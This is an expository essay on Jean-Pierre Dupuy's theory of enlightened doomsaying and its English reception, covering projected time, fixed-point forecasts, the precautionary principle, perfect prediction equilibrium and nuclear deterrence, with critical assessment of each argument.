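# Jean-Pierre Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying and its English-language readers, 2013 to 2023

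## What is enlightened doomsaying, and how did it reach English readers?

Enlightened doomsaying is a proposal by the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy about how to face disasters on the scale of nuclear war or runaway climate change. Dupuy holds that people fail to prevent such disasters because they do not believe what they know about them. He argues that they should treat the catastrophe as fated, and that this belief should move them to prevent it. He set out the idea in 2002 in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, which had no English translation for twenty years.

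Dupuy, born in 1941, trained as an engineer at the École Polytechnique, the French state's elite engineering school, which he entered in 1960, and then at the École des Mines. He later taught social and political philosophy at the Polytechnique and set up a philosophy research centre there. On his Stanford University page, which dates from shortly before the 2022 translation, he writes that he has taught at Stanford for one quarter a year for 38 years, and that catastrophe has taken up a good part of his research since 2001. He has also chaired the ethics committee of the French nuclear safety authority.

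Dupuy draws on many thinkers, four of whom matter here. He starts from a problem posed by Hans Jonas, the German philosopher who called for an ethics on behalf of the future. Günther Anders, a friend of Jonas from their student days at Marburg, wrote the parable that Dupuy retells in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, in which Noah dresses in mourning for people who will drown tomorrow. Ivan Illich, the Austrian-born social critic, supplied the idea of counterproductivity, that large institutions such as medicine or transport defeat their own purpose once they grow past a certain point. Dupuy has also worked since the late 1970s with the ideas of René Girard, the French theorist of violence and the sacred.

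### The books, in French and in English

The theory's account of time is older than its account of catastrophe, and it appeared in English first. Between 1989 and 2000 Dupuy published papers in English on rational choice, including one on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about how to choose when a predictor has already foreseen the choice. *Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005) cites these papers as the source of "projected time", the picture of a fixed future on which enlightened doomsaying depends. The article, on the ethics of nanotechnology, is an early statement in English of the whole argument. Another is *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a talk Dupuy gave at Stanford in April 2005, which the online journal *Anthropoetics* printed. It moves in a few pages from Jonas to the claim that the future is real.

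The books came later. Malcolm DeBevoise translated all five of those that bear on catastrophe, the founding one together with Mark Rogin Anspach.

| French original | English translation |
|---|---|
| *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, 2002 | *How to Think About Catastrophe*, 2022 |
| *Petite métaphysique des tsunamis*, 2005 | *A Short Treatise on the Metaphysics of Tsunamis*, 2015 |
| *La Marque du sacré*, 2009 | *The Mark of the Sacred*, 2013 |
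| *L'Avenir de l'économie*, 2012 | *Economy and the Future*, 2014 |
| *La guerre qui ne peut pas avoir lieu*, 2018 | *The War That Must Not Occur*, 2023 |

English readers thus began with Dupuy's work on religion. In *The Mark of the Sacred*, he argues that the sacred once kept human violence in check, and that a society which denies its sacred origins no longer knows its own limits and has no defence against the catastrophes it is bringing about. In *Economy and the Future*, Dupuy (2014) argues that the world's leaders fear the markets because they have lost faith in the future, and that a healthy economy needs people to believe the future remains open. This seems at odds with his doctrine of a fixed future, though the book's conclusion is titled "The Way Out from Fatalism".

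Dupuy's *A Short Treatise on the Metaphysics of Tsunamis* (2015) is about how people assign blame. After the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 and the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, observers read a natural disaster as the result of human evil. Auschwitz and Hiroshima led to the opposite confusion, and survivors of the atomic bomb likened it to a natural disaster. Dupuy concludes that when a crime is great enough, people lose the ability to judge it as a crime. This bears fairly directly on future catastrophes, the subject of his last chapter, because people who see the harm they do as a blow from nature will not think it is their responsibility to prevent it.

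The founding book, Dupuy's *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022), appeared in English only then, though he wrote it in the aftermath of the attacks of September 11, 2001. It has twelve chapters in three parts. As Childs describes them in *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, the first two parts attack the existing ways of thinking about risk, above all the economic ones, and the last lays out the metaphysics that is to replace them. Dupuy's book on nuclear war, *The War That Must Not Occur*, followed within a year or so. In it he calls nuclear war the template for his rational doomsaying and claims that a catastrophe of that size, once possible, is bound to occur, yet people may be able to postpone it for ever.

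The delay made the argument hard to check for readers without French. Before 2022 they could find the technical papers on choice and time, which contain little about catastrophe, and a handful of short pieces on catastrophe, which leave out most of the technique. Dupuy acknowledged this gap at Stanford. After stating the central paradox of his proposal, he told his listeners that the full solution required a metaphysical development for which the talk was not the place, and he gave them what he called a fleeting idea of it. The three books that appeared in English between 2013 and 2015 had been written for French readers, who could already own the missing volume.

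### Jonas's problem of foresight

Modern technology has effects so large and lasting that we have a duty to foresee them before we choose. But it also sets off processes too complex for anyone to foresee. Under a widely shared principle of ethics, "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. It seems, then, that we both have a pressing duty to foresee these effects and cannot have one. Dupuy takes this problem from Jonas and calls it an aporia, a difficulty with no way through.

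Dupuy and Grinbaum use a conjecture that the mathematician John von Neumann put forward in 1948 to explain why the effects should be unforeseeable in principle, and not just hard to work out. Above a certain threshold of complexity, von Neumann supposed, it is simpler to describe a structure than to describe everything it can do. One then learns what a system does by building it. Engineers who want to reproduce the self-organisation of living things will count themselves successful when their creations surprise them, so losing control becomes part of the design rather than the error it was in older stories about sorcerers' apprentices.

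The aporia is probably less strict than Dupuy makes it. He words the duty as one to "try and anticipate" the consequences, and we can try, and may partly succeed. Taken strictly, the principle that ought implies can would also remove the duty, and with it the contradiction. A serious practical predicament remains, because our need for foresight grows with our power while our capacity for it shrinks. Dupuy goes further, following Jonas in holding that there is no ethics without metaphysics and concluding that we must give up the common-sense view that the future is not yet real.

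Dupuy takes different positions in his two early English texts on which moral theory suits the predicament. In the Stanford talk, he argues that high stakes oblige us to judge acts by their consequences. In the article with Grinbaum, this approach fails, as do its rivals, because it handles uncertainty by assigning probabilities to outcomes, which Jonas thought irresponsible when the worst outcome is ruin. Much of Dupuy's case against the precautionary principle depends on the same question about probabilities.

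### The case against the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against grave and irreversible damage. Dupuy and Grinbaum use the definition in the French Barnier law of 1995, which also requires the measures to be effective and proportionate, at an economically acceptable cost. (At Stanford, Dupuy credited the same wording to the Maastricht treaty, which names the principle but does not define it.) The proportionality requirement is already a problem, because nobody can tell which measure is proportionate without knowing how bad the damage would be.

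Dupuy's more basic complaint is that the legal text mistakes the kind of uncertainty at issue. It refers to the absence of certainty "given the current state" of knowledge, as if the gap lay in us and more research would close it. Dupuy thinks the gap lies in our relation to the things themselves, for several reasons. Ecosystems absorb abuse with little visible effect until they reach a threshold and flip into another state, so the warning comes too late. In technical systems, positive feedback magnifies small early accidents until their results look inevitable. Some predictions are logically impossible, since whoever could predict tomorrow's knowledge would have it today. If traders learned the date on which a financial bubble would burst, it would burst at once. Finally, the principle applies when people know they are uncertain, and in the worst cases they may not know.

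Dupuy himself states the best reply, which comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage. In the 1950s Savage showed how to treat a probability as a measure of one person's degree of belief, which that person's choices reveal so long as they are consistent with one another. Such a probability doesn't require a record of repeated trials, so people can give odds on an election that will take place only once. Someone who does not know the probability of a disaster can spread their belief over the possible values and calculate from there. A planner unsure where a threshold lies can likewise assign probabilities to its possible positions, and the expected harm from each further step will then rise as the danger comes nearer. Dupuy even opens his Stanford talk with a probability of this kind, the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that humankind has no better than an even chance of surviving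 the century.

Dupuy answers that human finitude is not a gap in our information. Only an infinite calculator could predict the fall of a die, so the uncertainty is objective for us. But probability works very well on dice, so his argument has to rest on his further point that catastrophes, unlike throws of a die, do not repeat. Yet Savage's method is suited to events that do not repeat.

Dupuy and Grinbaum also argue from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961. One urn holds ten red balls and ten black, and a second holds twenty red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player picks an urn and bets on the colour of a ball drawn from it. Under Savage's rules, nobody should strictly prefer the first urn, because a player who suspects that the second holds more of one colour can choose that urn and bet on that colour, and a player with no suspicion should be indifferent. Yet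 Ellsberg found that even some prominent economists supported a strict preference for the first urn. Dupuy and Grinbaum infer that people shy away from what they cannot know, and that when they face an event without precedent, they freeze instead of assigning probabilities.

This may well be right as psychology, but it does not refute Savage's theory as a standard for how to choose, and the article itself calls the preference for the first urn irrational. The strongest part of the complaint concerns unknown unknowns, because nobody can assign a probability to an outcome they have not thought of. If Savage is right that subjective probabilities are enough in every case, precaution is only prevention with poorer data, and Dupuy is right to call most applications of the precautionary principle cost-benefit analysis under a grander name. But he then loses his reason for thinking that such analysis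 is inadequate.

His next charge is that probabilistic reasoning leaves out moral luck, the dependence of moral judgement on results that the agent did not control. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black and one third are white, one should bet on black, and that bet was right even if a white ball comes out. But suppose a man drives home drunk, brakes late at a red light and skids just past the pedestrian crossing. If he kills a child on the crossing, the law and his neighbours will judge him differently than if it had been empty, although he drove in the same way. Dupuy adds that the outcome still matters for a sober driver who has nothing to reproach himself for. He also cites the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a painter, "Gauguin", who deserts his family for Tahiti and whose choice only later success could justify. Dupuy thinks humanity has made the same kind of choice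 with its technology. We cannot know how that choice will be judged, but we know the judgement will depend on how things turn out.

The bet on the urn tests rationality and the drive home tests morals, so two things change between the examples. One could also hold that both drunk drivers deserve the same blame because they took the same risk. And a judgement available only afterwards can't tell anyone what to do beforehand. Dupuy uses it only to argue that, since later generations will judge by the result, we have reason now to rule out the result after which they could only say "too late".

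Dupuy's main objection to the precautionary principle is that it misidentifies why people fail to act. Its defenders suppose that uncertainty holds people back, but he thinks people cannot believe the worst will happen, even when they know it will. He says that before anyone talked of precaution, governments waited for disaster instead of practising prevention. He cites the English researcher David Fleming, who found that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think it has a solution. Dupuy's main case is climate change. He writes that scientists had announced it more than a quarter of a century earlier, and that about half of the spread in their forecasts of warming by 2100, which ranged from two to six degrees Celsius, came from not knowing what people would do about emissions. That part of the uncertainty reflects people's own indecision rather than missing evidence,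 so it does not justify waiting.

A defender of the principle could accept all this and reply that it exists to remove that excuse. Inaction is also weak evidence of disbelief, since a government may believe the forecasts and still prefer that other countries bear the expense. Dupuy's own case also contains a tension, because he treats the coming catastrophes as unpredictable when he discusses uncertainty but says there is "no uncertainty here, or very little" when he discusses disbelief. The two claims can be reconciled if we know roughly where we are heading but not when we will cross the threshold or what lies beyond it, and his remarks on climate fit that reading. If he is right about disbelief, more research will not produce the missing belief. He turns to projected time to make the catastrophe credible before it happens.

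## How could treating a catastrophe as fated help to avert it?

Projected time is a remedy for disbelief, and Dupuy takes his best description of that disbelief from the French philosopher Henri Bergson. War with Germany seemed to Bergson "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible" until the day in August 1914 when he learned that Germany had declared it. He was shocked, and he believed the war would be a catastrophe even if France won. But his strongest feeling was a kind of admiration for how easily something so dreadful had gone from an idea to a fact.

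In his Stanford talk, Dupuy concludes that a catastrophe becomes possible only by happening. He takes this idea from Bergson, who held that an artist creates the possibility of a work together with the work. After September 11, 2001, people said that the worst had now become possible, as though it had not been possible the day before. Dupuy notes the common-sense objection that if it happened, it must have been possible all along. His point is much easier to accept as a claim about what people can believe. Primo Levi, the Italian writer who survived Auschwitz, asked why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the platform at Birkenau. He answered with an old German adage, which Dupuy repeats, that what is not morally possible cannot exist. Bergson and Levi both attest to this kind of disbelief, but their accounts don't show how common it is.

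Once a catastrophe has happened, it soon looks like part of the normal order of things. Less than a month after the World Trade Center fell, Dupuy says, the American authorities had to remind citizens how grave the attack had been. A catastrophe that people prevent goes on looking impossible, and their efforts look needless, so those who wait for proof that prevention was worthwhile will get it only where prevention has failed. Jonas protested against mocking the alarmists when a catastrophe has been averted: "To have been wrong may have been their merit."

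### Two pictures of time

Dupuy traces the disbelief to a picture of time that most of us hold without noticing. In this picture, which he calls occurring time, time is a tree with the past as its trunk and a future that branches at each decision. Events follow one branch, and the others are never realised. Planners who write scenarios rely on this view. Dupuy and Grinbaum cite Bertrand de Jouvenel, a French pioneer of the method, who denied that there could be a science of the future because the future holds only possibilities. In *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), the philosopher Corry Shores gives the example of a chart from the UN's climate panel, on which warming by 2100 branches from about 1.5 °C to nearly 5 °C, depending on what governments do.

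Dupuy objects that the tree of possible futures always has a branch without the catastrophe. In his book on nuclear war, he writes that if a catastrophe is merely possible, it also might not happen, and so people lack a strong enough motive to delay it.

Projected time is a loop between two points. People anticipate the future and react to what they anticipate, and their reactions bring that future about. Dupuy calls the earlier point the "past", as our present would be to someone looking back from later on. In this kind of time the future is fixed, and any event that is not part of the present or the future is impossible. Dupuy thinks we already live with something like this. Forecasters announce next year's economic growth or the result of an election as if it were already fixed, although they and their audience know that people's actions will produce it.

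Shores reports that in a 2013 talk Dupuy required a metaphysics only to be consistent and "not true, but useful" for the problem at hand, so Dupuy does not ask anyone to accept that time really is a loop. In a 2018 article on nuclear deterrence, he compared this with the mathematician Henri Poincaré's view that we choose one geometry over another for its convenience. He also builds on an argument by the ancient Greek logician Diodorus that three plausible axioms cannot all hold: the past is fixed, the possible cannot give rise to the impossible, and the future is open. Projected time drops the third axiom.

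A warning means something different in each of the two pictures. Suppose a scientist announces a famine so that governments will send grain, and the grain arrives in time. In occurring time, the announcement described the branch that events would have followed without the grain. It was never a prediction, so nobody can call the scientist wrong. It will always be true that the famine could have happened. Dupuy's own example is a traffic report that warns drivers off a road so that it won't become congested.

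Prevention of this ordinary kind makes no sense in projected time. People have a reason to prevent something only if they think it possible. If they succeed, it does not happen, and in projected time what never happens was never possible, so they had nothing to prevent. Dupuy accepts this consequence and therefore needs another way to avert the catastrophe.

### Noah and Jonah

In the founding book, as Childs quotes it, Dupuy wants people to predict catastrophes "so that they will not come true". Anders's parable of Noah shows both the appeal and the difficulty of this. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that never comes and nobody takes seriously. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, which custom allows only to someone mourning a child or a wife, and goes into the city. When a curious crowd asks who has died, he tells them that many have, and that they themselves are the dead. They ask when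 this happened, and he says tomorrow. "The day after tomorrow, the flood will be something that has been," he says, and he has come to mourn them now because nobody will be left to do it later. Then he goes home and takes off the sackcloth. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help build an ark "so that it may become false". A roofer soon joins them, because it is raining over the mountains.

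Noah's earlier warnings had failed. His mourning works because he speaks of the deaths as facts, yet his helpers come in order to make his words untrue.

The prophet Jonah faced the same problem. In Shores's retelling, God orders Jonah to prophesy against Nineveh, and Jonah runs away. He later gives in and tells the Ninevites that their city will fall in forty days. They fast and repent, and God spares them. Dupuy supposes that Jonah fled because he foresaw this outcome and did not want to become a false prophet. Noah is a little better off, since the ark will not stop the flood and only his prediction of the deaths becomes false. Dupuy finds the paradox again in the killer judge, a figure from Voltaire's *Zadig* who kills people because they are destined to commit a crime, and so prevents the crime.

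Dupuy invented projected time partly to solve the problem of Jonah, whose prophecy of doom proved false because it helped to avert the doom. Dupuy wants a prophecy that is true when the prophet makes it and still helps to avert the doom.

### Causing and depending

Dupuy has to explain how people can react to a fixed future without any signal travelling backwards in time, so he separates causation from counterfactual dependence. One thing depends counterfactually on another if it would have been different had the other been different, whether or not the other caused it. Shores gives the example of someone who is in Ankara now but might have been in New York. If they were in New York now, they could not have been in Ankara a second ago. Where they were a second ago therefore depends counterfactually on where they are now, though their present location did not cause the earlier one.

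*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), a game-theory paper that Dupuy wrote with two colleagues, describes players who predict one another's moves. A player reasons that if she were to make a certain move, the other player would have predicted it and acted differently. In projected time, then, the past depends counterfactually on the present. Her move has no effect on the past, but if she were to move differently, the prediction would have been different, and so would the past.

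In projected time, the present causes the future, but the future is fixed, so acting differently now would not change it. Dupuy's example is Oedipus, who was going to kill his father and marry his mother whatever he and his parents did to avoid it. Shores asks how the future can depend on the present causally but not counterfactually. Philosophers of causation do recognise such cases. If one assassin shoots while another waits in reserve, the first causes the death, but the victim would have died anyway. The second assassin explains why the death would still have happened, whereas in projected time the only explanation is fate.

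### The search for a fixed point

When a forecast changes what people do, the forecaster has to allow for that change. If a report says a bridge will be jammed, drivers go elsewhere and it stays clear, but if the report says it will be clear, drivers head for it and it jams. Somewhere in between, there may be a volume of traffic that, once announced, attracts exactly that volume. A forecast that remains true after people react to it is called a fixed point. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019), a paper that extends the idea to quantum theory, states the condition that the prediction must cause the outcome and also depend counterfactually on it.

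Dupuy's favourite example is French economic planning as conceived by Pierre Massé, who headed the state planning office in the early 1960s. The economist Roger Guesnerie describes the planners as using research and consultation to find an image of the future that people would want and would believe in strongly enough to bring about by their own actions. If steelmakers, builders and railways all expect the economy to grow by 5 per cent a year, each invests for that growth and together they produce it, which makes the forecast a fixed point. A plan for 15 per cent would fail because nobody would believe it. A forecast of stagnation might well be a fixed point too, so the planners had to choose one that people would want.

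Enlightened doomsaying applies the same method to a future that nobody wants. Dupuy rewrites Guesnerie's formula to ask for an image of the future repulsive and credible enough to make people block it. He sees that a forecast of certain catastrophe would refute itself, because people who believed it would act and prevent the catastrophe. This argument assumes that people would act. If they gave up instead, the forecast would come true, and Shores notes that Dupuy also rejects certain doom because it might discourage people. A forecast of certain safety would also prove false, because it would give nobody a reason to act and the catastrophe would then come.

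Dupuy's solution is to add three words to the formula, so that people will block the catastrophe "barring an accident". He gives the accident a very small weight, ε, which leaves 1−ε for success. Because the deterrent effect of the foreseen catastrophe fails with probability ε, he says, it works with probability 1−ε. In occurring time that would be a tautology, since the two numbers must add up to 1, but Dupuy means the "because" seriously. People react to the trace of catastrophe that remains in their future. If ε is 0, no trace remains and nothing deters them, so the reasoning holds for every tiny positive value of ε but fails at 0.

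### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and Dupuy uses nothing like them. Suppose experts publish a probability *p* for some catastrophe, and people take more care the higher *p* is, so the actual probability becomes 0.5/(1+50*p*).

| Published forecast | Resulting probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 0.1% | about 48% |
| 1% | about 33% |
| 9% | about 9% |
| 50% | about 2% |
| 100% | about 1% |

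A forecast comes out right when *p* equals the probability given by the formula. This gives 50*p*² + *p* − 0.5 = 0, whose only positive solution is about 0.09. The resulting probability falls as the forecast rises, so the two can be equal at only one value. If people were a hundred times more responsive, with 5,000 in place of 50, the solution would drop to about 0.01, but it would never reach 0 however responsive they were.

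If experts announced that catastrophe was certain, the risk would fall to 1 per cent, lower than if they gave an accurate forecast. But the announcement would be false, and people might not believe it a second time.

In the example, 9 per cent is the chance that events will take one branch and not the other. Dupuy does not interpret ε this way, because projected time has no branches. For him the accident is already actual, written into the future like a slip of the pen. He compares the fixed point to a superposition in quantum mechanics, in which the fated accident and its non-occurrence are both present. This remains an analogy, because the talk includes no counterpart to interference, the effect that makes quantum probabilities behave differently from ordinary ones. Dupuy and Grinbaum likewise insist that the catastrophe's "vanishing, but non-zero weight" is not an objective probability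 and is unrelated to how often such things happen.

The two accounts also differ for values close to zero. In the example, a forecast of 0.1 per cent does hardly more good than a forecast of 0, because people barely respond to so small a number. Dupuy needs even a tiny weight to deter them, which can happen only if they respond to the catastrophe being in their future at all. This is why he wants them to regard it as fated, which he hopes will make it harder to dismiss than a one-in-a-thousand chance.

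Dupuy and Grinbaum find this attitude in Sir John Stevens, then head of London's Metropolitan Police. In March 2004 Stevens said it was inevitable that some terrorist attack would get through, and that his job was to make sure it did not. Bombers killed 52 people in London the following year. His remark also has an ordinary reading, since a police force facing many plots can expect to miss one eventually and still try to stop each of them. Dupuy and Grinbaum want people to live with the damage as if it were inevitable and to keep revising the forecast, because each reaction to it changes the situation it described.

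### Shores's reconstruction

Shores pieces the theory together from Dupuy's books, articles and talks, and ε plays very little part in the result. Shores starts with a simplified version, in which the catastrophe will certainly happen, but on no particular date, and people can always act to put it off. The prophecy remains true, and people stay vigilant because they know what will follow if they relax. Dupuy comes close to this version in *Economy and the Future*, where he writes that fate may forget about us for a very long time, "but not forever". Shores sets it aside because Dupuy denies elsewhere that the catastrophe itself can be the fixed point. Yet Dupuy seems to return to it in his book on nuclear war, where the postponement no longer has a limit. Strictly, if people postpone the catastrophe for ever, it never happens, so only the wording in *Economy and the Future* keeps the prophecy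 true.

In the full version, the fixed point is a date after the catastrophe, t3. Speaking in the present, t1, the prophet says that the catastrophe will necessarily have happened by t3, at an unspecified moment in between, t2. Anders's Noah speaks this way when he tells the crowd what the flood will be the day after tomorrow. Guggenberger (2017), in *Enlightened Doomsaying*, describes the same standpoint as one from which people look back and ask what they could have done.

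Suppose that t3 arrives and nothing has happened. In *Economy and the Future*, Dupuy ties the truth of statements about what is possible or necessary to the moment when someone makes them. *The Mark of the Sacred* gives the example of an object that has a property until a certain time, after which it is true that the object never had it. In the same way, the prophecy can be true at t1 and become false at t3, whereas on the ordinary view it was false from the start. A prediction can then be true without ever coming true, which would clear Jonah. Dupuy thinks that ordinary people already reason like this about personal tragedies, which they do not regard as inevitable beforehand but afterwards feel were bound to happen.

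Shores believes this makes the model logically consistent, but also raises several doubts in an endnote. People who reach t3 safely would presumably have to start a new loop with a new date. If they kept doing so, the failed prophecies and the actual course of events would together look much like the branching tree that Dupuy wanted to abandon. And if the later date is indefinite after all, the simplified version would work just as well.

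The reconstruction also fits poorly with the idea of a fixed point, because a prophecy dated to t3 stops being true exactly when people have reacted well. The version with ε fits better because its forecast allows for both the accident and its absence, so a safe arrival at t3 does not refute it. But it is a much weaker warning. Noah told the crowd they would all be dead tomorrow, and under Dupuy's amendment he would have had to tell them they would survive, barring an accident.

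## Is the argument coherent, and would it move people to act?

Ghislain Fourny, Stéphane Reiche and Dupuy give the most exact version of projected time in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, a paper on game theory. They ask how two players would behave if both knew from the start how their game would end and why, and they prove that such a game always has exactly one stable ending. If it had none, or several, it would be hard to make sense of a future that people foresee and then bring about by reacting to it.

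The players in Fourny and his co-authors' work reason like people who take one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if he foresaw that the agent would take it alone, and left it empty if not. Those who take both boxes reason that the million is either there or not, so taking the  second box gains them $1,000 in either case. They assume that the prediction would have been the same whatever they chose, and so could have been wrong. Those who take one box assume that if they had chosen differently, the prediction would have been different too, as the past would be in projected time. There is still no consensus on the puzzle, and Fourny and his co-authors claim only that each side is rational given its own assumption.

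### The trust game

The theory covers games in which players move in turn, see every earlier move and never value two outcomes equally. In one such game, Peter moves first. If he stops, both players get 0. If he trusts Mary, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or betray him, which gives her 2 and him -1.

Game theorists usually solve such games by backward induction, starting with the last move. Mary would rather have 2 than 1, so she would betray Peter. He expects this and stops, so both get 0, although both would have preferred 1.

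Perfect prediction starts from the first move instead. If both players knew that the game would end in betrayal, Peter would stop to avoid losing 1, and there would be no betrayal. Betrayal therefore cannot be the outcome they both foresee, so they rule it out. Trusting Mary now leads only to cooperation, which Peter prefers to stopping, and the game ends with 1 each. When her turn comes, Mary can reason that if she were going to betray Peter, he would have foreseen it and stopped, and she would not have a turn.

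A sceptic will say that Mary does have a turn and nothing prevents her from taking the 2. The theory's defenders can reply only that she would then not be the kind of player it describes. The logic also looks odd, because Peter's option of stopping eliminates betrayal and is then eliminated itself. Fourny and his co-authors answer that a false supposition can imply anything. "The game ends in betrayal" implies that Peter stops, but since the game does not end that way, it doesn't follow that he does. I think this answer is logically sound, though it will not persuade anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

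The general proof is short. At each turn, the player strikes out every outcome that is worse for them than every outcome still available through some other move. Their favourite outcome always survives, so at least one remains. Suppose outcomes survived under two different moves. The worst of these would be worse than everything left under the other move, so the player should already have struck it out. Only one move therefore survives at each turn, and the players follow these moves to a single outcome.

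This outcome is also Pareto-optimal, which means that no other outcome is better for both players. Some player struck out each of the other outcomes because another move guaranteed that player more. The surviving outcome gives that player at least the guaranteed amount, so the discarded one cannot be better for both.

Backward induction has its own difficulty, which the theory avoids. In one game, a referee adds dollars to a pot one at a time while two players take turns either pocketing the pot or leaving it. Backward induction implies that the first player takes the first dollar. But to reach that conclusion, the players have to assume that they would both be rational at later turns, which rational players would never reach. Perfect predictors consider only the turns they will actually have, and in the version that Fourny and his co-authors analyse, they let the pot grow to the end.

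### The same rules applied to deterrence

Deterrence has the same structure as the trust game. An attacker can stay at home, which gives both sides 0, or attack. The defender can then surrender, which gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, or retaliate, which gives both sides −N, where N is large. Fourny and his co-authors do not discuss this game, but under their rules the attack goes ahead. An attacker who foresaw retaliation would stay at home, so retaliation cannot be the foreseen outcome and both players rule it out. Attacking then leads only to surrender, which gives the attacker 1 instead of 0.

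Their faster algorithm gives the same answer. It picks the move that contains the attacker's best payoff, which is to attack, and discards every outcome of attacking that is worse for the attacker than the best payoff from any other move. That payoff is 0, so the algorithm discards retaliation, leaving surrender as the outcome.

Backward induction also predicts an attack here, because a defender who would lose N by retaliating prefers to lose 1 by surrendering. The methods give different predictions when the defender is vengeful and would rather retaliate than surrender, for example valuing surrender at −2 and retaliation at −1.

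| Game | Backward induction | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Peter stops (0, 0) | Trust and cooperation (1, 1) |
| Deterrence | Attack and surrender (1, −1) | Attack and surrender (1, −1) |
| Deterrence with a vengeful defender | No attack (0, 0) | Attack and surrender (1, −2) |

Under backward induction, the vengeful defender deters the attack because the attacker can foresee the retaliation, but under perfect prediction the defender's willingness to retaliate has no effect. In its appendix, *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* sorts games of this shape into 18 kinds, according to how each player ranks the three outcomes. The two methods give different results for only three kinds. One is the trust game, where both players do better under perfect prediction. In the other two, including the vengeful defender game, the second player does worse.

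This happens because the theory makes no assumptions about what players would do at turns they never reach. But a deterrent, when it works, depends on a reply that the defender never has to make. The theory also leaves out chance moves, so it can't represent the accident to which Dupuy gives the weight ε. The proof shows that one form of projected time is consistent, but it doesn't support the claim that a foreseen catastrophe deters, and its rules suggest the opposite.

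### Nuclear weapons and the missing threat

Dupuy modelled enlightened doomsaying on nuclear war, where the central problem is again the credibility of the threat. Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that a state which has already suffered a first strike would gain nothing by retaliating and would only start an escalation that ended in its own annihilation. A minimally rational state would therefore not retaliate, and its enemy knows that. Criminal law can deter because people see offenders punished, but nuclear deterrence cannot rely on such examples, because even one failure would be too many.

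One way to make a nuclear threat believable is to seem mad. Richard Nixon told his chief of staff that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. The American strategist Thomas Schelling proposed a subtler solution, "the threat that leaves something to chance". The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas explains it in an interview, *Schelling, la dissuasion et la chance* (Pelopidas, Frozel Barros and Motta, 2019). His interviewers would believe him if he threatened to leave should the conversation go badly, but not if he threatened to shoot them both with a bazooka. In a nuclear crisis, however, a threat can work even if the enemy doubts that a leader would choose to retaliate, because events might lead both sides into nuclear war anyway. Pelopidas objects that Schelling treated this danger as a limited risk to which he could assign probabilities, and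 set accidental escalation aside.

Existential deterrence does away with the threat. On this view, arsenals deter merely by existing, whatever anyone intends to do with them. The American philosopher David Lewis, one of its defenders, wrote, "You don't tangle with tigers". Inference's *Mad Made World*, an essay that the online review's editors adapted from Dupuy's French, objects that the tiger deters only if each state believes that the others are in awe of it, so deterrence still depends on what the other side believes.

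Dupuy's solution is to put the catastrophe in a fixed future. Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of nuclear strategy, wrote that deterrence works well partly because of a "lurking fear" that it may fail, and that in such circumstances one does not tempt fate. Dupuy takes "fate" seriously. In the essay, the future contains both the escalation, which gives deterrence a chance to work, and its absence, which means the adversaries are not bound to destroy each other. He thinks that if the war were only one of several possible futures, people would count on the others.

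I doubt that existential deterrence needs a new account of time, and nothing in Lewis's remark requires one. People keep away from tigers because a tiger might bite, and they do not have to think the bite is fated. A real chance of disaster is enough if they take it seriously. Dupuy's claim that they will not is again about psychology, and it needs evidence about how leaders and publics think.

### Rational, and an abomination

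Dupuy's moral argument begins with a conflict between two theories. If threatening a million North Korean civilians is the only way to keep the peace, a moralist who looks only at consequences will say it is right to form the intention to kill them. A moralist who believes in absolute duties will say killing them is wrong. These two judgements contradict each other only if it is wrong to intend whatever it is wrong to do. Defenders of the French arsenal reject that principle. They say France forms the intention to kill up to sixty million people so that it will never have to kill them.

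Existential deterrence removes this defence, because it no longer relies on intentions. Dupuy argues that if the future is fixed, what can happen and what does happen are the same. A state with the means to kill a billion people has therefore "already, as it were, killed them". He concludes that deterrence can be defended as rational in theory, but that it is then a moral abomination.

The same metaphysics could also imply that the nuclear powers are innocent. If the war never comes, then in projected time the arsenals could never have killed a billion people, and there was no killing to condemn. It is also hard to see how a picture of time adopted for its usefulness, not its truth, could make anyone guilty of killing people who are still alive. It is easier to argue that the arsenals are wrong because they expose millions of people to a serious risk of death without their consent, and that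 argument works in ordinary time.

### Fallible people and lucky escapes

Ward Wilson, who directs a project on rethinking nuclear weapons at a British-American security institute, objected to Dupuy's essay in a letter to Inference (2018). He accused Dupuy of assuming, like the Cold War strategists, that people are rational. Wilson sees no paradox in deterrence. He argues that it works "reasonably well" but would have to work perfectly, which it cannot do because human beings make and judge the threats. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, Fidel Castro urged the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if war seemed imminent.

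Dupuy replied that Wilson had radically misunderstood him. He had spent much of his career criticising the theory of rational choice, and he sits on the board of a French group that campaigns for nuclear disarmament. In his view, Wilson is the one who puts too much faith in reason, by supposing that deterrence would be safe if people were rational. Dupuy argues that rationality can itself lead to horrors, and gives the example of the high priest Caiaphas, who argued that it was expedient for one man to die for the people. Economists would call that sacrifice Pareto-optimal, so the theorem on perfect prediction, which guarantees a Pareto-optimal outcome, does not rule out such horrors.

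The reply deals with the charge about rationality but not with the argument from fallibility. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance over a century would be about 63 per cent, and over a long enough time war would become almost certain. Wilson can reach nearly the same conclusion as Dupuy, that a possible nuclear war will eventually happen, using only ordinary probabilities and an open future. His conclusion also implies that people should reduce the yearly risk. It would fail only if that risk fell fast enough.

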